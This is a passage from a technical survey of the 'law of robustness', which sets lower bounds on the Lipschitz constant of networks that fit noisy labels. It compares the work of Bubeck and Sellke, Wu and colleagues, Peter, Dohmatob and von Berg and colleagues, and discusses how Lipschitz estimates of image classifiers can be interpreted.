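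For ImageNet, with 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke guess an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 pixel values. This gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of 2021. But the estimate of 40 dimensions that they cite would give only 560 million. The LipNeXt model of Hu and colleagues has 2 billion parameters, yet it certifies only 41.2% of images at a radius of 0.14. This doesn't contradict the law, which gives a necessary number of parameters, not a sufficient one. But the law's prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension, which nobody can measure reliably.

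The law also needs several assumptions:

- **Noisy labels.** Without noise, a smooth function could be exactly right everywhere. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. With two classes labelled ±1, this gives a noise variance of 0.128, and for a perfect fit the factor ε/s is 0.36.
- **A fit below the noise level.** A network that stops training once its error reaches the noise level escapes the conclusion.
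- **Parameters of limited size.** One enormous parameter could encode a huge list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that breaks the law in this way.

For deep networks, the bound weakens with depth D to √(nd/(Dp)). Bubeck and Sellke remove the dependence on depth for networks whose product of layer norms is not exponentially large, because the bound depends on that product only through its logarithm. For the same reason, it matters little here that the product is a loose estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The law also applies to a small network distilled from a large one, since the bound depends on the large network's size only through its logarithm.

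The argument also works in reverse, as a generalization bound. For functions with p parameters, d inputs and Lipschitz constant L, trained on n examples, Bubeck and Sellke bound the generalization gap by a term of order L√(p/(nd)), whereas counting parameters alone would give √(p/n). The limit on L in effect reduces the number of parameters from p to pL²/d, so a model with 10 million parameters, 3,072 inputs and L = 1 counts as having about 3,300. This is the most direct sense in which low worst-case sensitivity means a simple function, although constants and logarithms make the real bound weaker.

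### Data without isoperimetry

Photographs probably do not satisfy isoperimetry in all of their pixel dimensions. Wu and colleagues drop the assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. They prove that a function with p parameters that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/p). The factor √d disappears because the inputs may now vary mainly along a few directions, and a function with Lipschitz constant L can vary by as much as L along them, instead of only L/√d. Wu and colleagues conclude that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit. Their bound allows this but does not prove it, since a weaker lower bound is not evidence that a smooth fit exists. They also present the result as confirming the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, but that conjecture counts hidden units, each of which has about d parameters,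 so the conjectured bound is larger by a factor of √d.

Their second theorem holds for models of any size, and it states that every function that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). This is because many points in a ball have close neighbours, and a function that fits different noisy labels at two neighbours is steep between them. For 50,000 images with d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is too weak to matter in practice. The theorem does not use the effective dimension, but substituting it for d gives 1.5 for ImageNet's 14 million images in 40 dimensions.

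Peter instead weakens the isoperimetry assumption step by step while keeping the factor √d. One extension allows inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian, but it holds only up to about 16 parameters per training example, so it does not cover models large enough to fit the data smoothly. Another covers data made of several groups with different constants c and uses the average constant instead of the largest. A third covers dependent successive inputs, as in a time series, and leaves the rate unchanged.

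### Several outputs and the two norms

The fourth extension covers networks with k outputs, where the Frobenius and spectral scales can differ. Peter defines the Frobenius Lipschitz constant as the square root of the sum of the squared Lipschitz constants of the individual outputs. It combines each output's slope in the steepest direction at that output's steepest input, without dividing by √d, so it does not measure average-case sensitivity despite its name. It is at least as large as the ordinary Lipschitz constant and at most √k times as large.

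Peter proves that the Frobenius constant obeys the law at the same rate as a single output, with no dependence on k. For the ordinary constant, his bound is smaller by a factor of √k, which is about 3.2 for 10 classes and 32 for 1,000. This factor disappears if the label noise is independent of the input. For a fixed noise vector, the projection of the outputs onto that vector is a single-output function, so the single-output proof applies. If the noise depends on the input, it can point in the direction in which the outputs deviate at each input, and the proof then has to control all k outputs at once.

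Classification with a few wrong labels belongs to the harder case. If 3% of dog pictures are labeled "cat" or another wrong class, the noise vector for a dog differs from the noise vector for a cat. The noise is independent of the image only if the labels are completely unrelated to it. Peter leaves open whether the factor √k is a real effect or a weakness of the proof.

### Steep only where no data lie

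A function can have a large Lipschitz constant because of a region that no data ever reach, such as a narrow bump between the images. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) therefore calls a large Lipschitz constant uninformative and studies the root-mean-square length of the gradient over the input distribution. The models in the paper have one output, so the Jacobian is a single row and its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, this measure averages over inputs, but it still uses the worst direction at each input.

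A law of this kind cannot hold for every function because, as Bubeck and Sellke point out, a function with very narrow bumps can fit all the training labels with an exponentially small average squared gradient. Dohmatob instead proves lower bounds for particular families of models. In a random-features model, the hidden weights keep their random initial values and training changes only the output weights. A tangent model is the linear approximation of a network around its initial weights, and it describes very wide networks whose weights barely move. For a hidden layer of w units, the table gives his lower bounds for functions that memorise noisy labels, ignoring logarithms, alongside √(nd/p), where p is the number of trained weights.

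| Model | Trained weights p | Bound on the average gradient | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d | √n | √n |
| Random features, w proportional to d | w | √n | proportional to √n |
| Tangent model, w proportional to d | wd | √(n/w) | √(n/w) |
| Infinitely wide, d at least of order n | infinite | √n | 0 |

In the first three rows, the two laws give the same rate, but Dohmatob's conclusion is stronger because it applies at typical inputs and not just at the steepest one. The laws differ more in the last row. Bubeck and Sellke's law sets no minimum sensitivity for a model with infinitely many parameters, while Dohmatob shows that these particular models are still sensitive at infinite width, as long as d is at least of order n. Peter describes a related result by Bombari and colleagues that random-features models remain non-robust however many parameters they have, whereas some tangent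 models become robust once p reaches about nd.

A linear model shows why. Suppose n inputs of length 1 are nearly perpendicular and have random labels of ±1. The sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, is a weight vector that approximately fits all the labels. This vector is the model's gradient at every input, and its length is about √n, or 10 for 100 examples. The sum of bumps fits the same labels with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as n grows, but a linear model cannot represent it.

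Dohmatob's results do not cover networks whose hidden units adapt to the data during training, a group that includes most image classifiers in use. They also average over inputs spread evenly on a sphere, and real images would be rare among those inputs.

### A law for classifiers

Rescaling a network's scores changes its Lipschitz constant but not its predictions, so von Berg and colleagues replace the constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues called this quantity adversarial robustness in 2015. It is unaffected by the scale of the scores and by any steepness that does not bring the boundary closer to the data.

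Their main result concerns a finite set of classifiers. Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of the parameter count. Suppose that p is at least n, d is large, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, and even the best classifier in the set makes some errors on new data. Then, with high probability, every classifier whose training error is lower than the best classifier's error on new data by a fixed amount has a class stability of at most order √(p/(nd)). This is the reciprocal of Bubeck and Sellke's bound. This is consistent with the fact that if a function has Lipschitz constant L, any input where its output is ±1 lies at least 1/L from the function's nearest zero.

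For the example with 50,000 images of length 1, the average distance to the boundary is then at most about 0.018 with p = 50,000 and 0.1 with p = 1.5 million. A distance near 1 requires p to be about nd, or 154 million.

This rate requires the set of possible inputs to be connected and the region of one class to include its boundary. Without these conditions, von Berg and colleagues prove only a limit of order p/(n√d), which equals 1 when p is about 2.8 million. Their theorem therefore rules out stable memorisation for classifiers in general only below about n√d parameters.

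The theorem applies to networks with discontinuous outputs. Von Berg and colleagues consider it well suited to transformers because self-attention does not in general have a finite Lipschitz constant. For infinite families of networks, they use a second measure based on the margin between the scores, normalised for scale. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures rose with network width and followed test accuracy, while traditional norm-based measures were largely uninformative.

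### Drawing conclusions from a Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant can be estimated from above by the product of its layers' spectral norms, or from below by the largest spectral norm of the logit Jacobian at any training image. These estimates can be far apart. Suppose the product is 100,000, the largest measured norm is 40, and the margin at some image is 8. The product guarantees only that the decision boundary is at least 0.00006 away from that image. Using the measured norm instead would give 0.14, but this is not a guarantee because the true constant may be much larger than 40. A high product alone is therefore no evidence that the function is steep, and the function may be steep between the training images even when the measured maximum is low.

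A low upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is much more useful because it certifies individual predictions, as in networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit. But it does not show that the network has learned a pattern, which has to be checked by measuring accuracy on new data. A sum of bumps, one around each training example, fits coin-flip labels with a small Lipschitz constant. A smooth function can therefore result from memorisation alone when the n training examples, each of dimension d, are far apart and the model has about nd parameters.

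If the Jacobian's measured spectral norm is high at real images, the network is steep at those images and not only far from the data. Even so, a small step in the steepest direction may not change the predicted class. Without such measurements, a large global Lipschitz constant could come from the scale of the logits or from inputs that never occur.

The law of robustness sometimes lets us draw conclusions about a model's worst-case sensitivity without measuring it. If a model fits every label of a noisy dataset with far fewer than nd parameters, and the inputs nearly satisfy isoperimetry, its Lipschitz constant should be much larger than that of the smoothest function that fits the same labels. For photographs, this inference is only as reliable as the estimate of their effective dimension.
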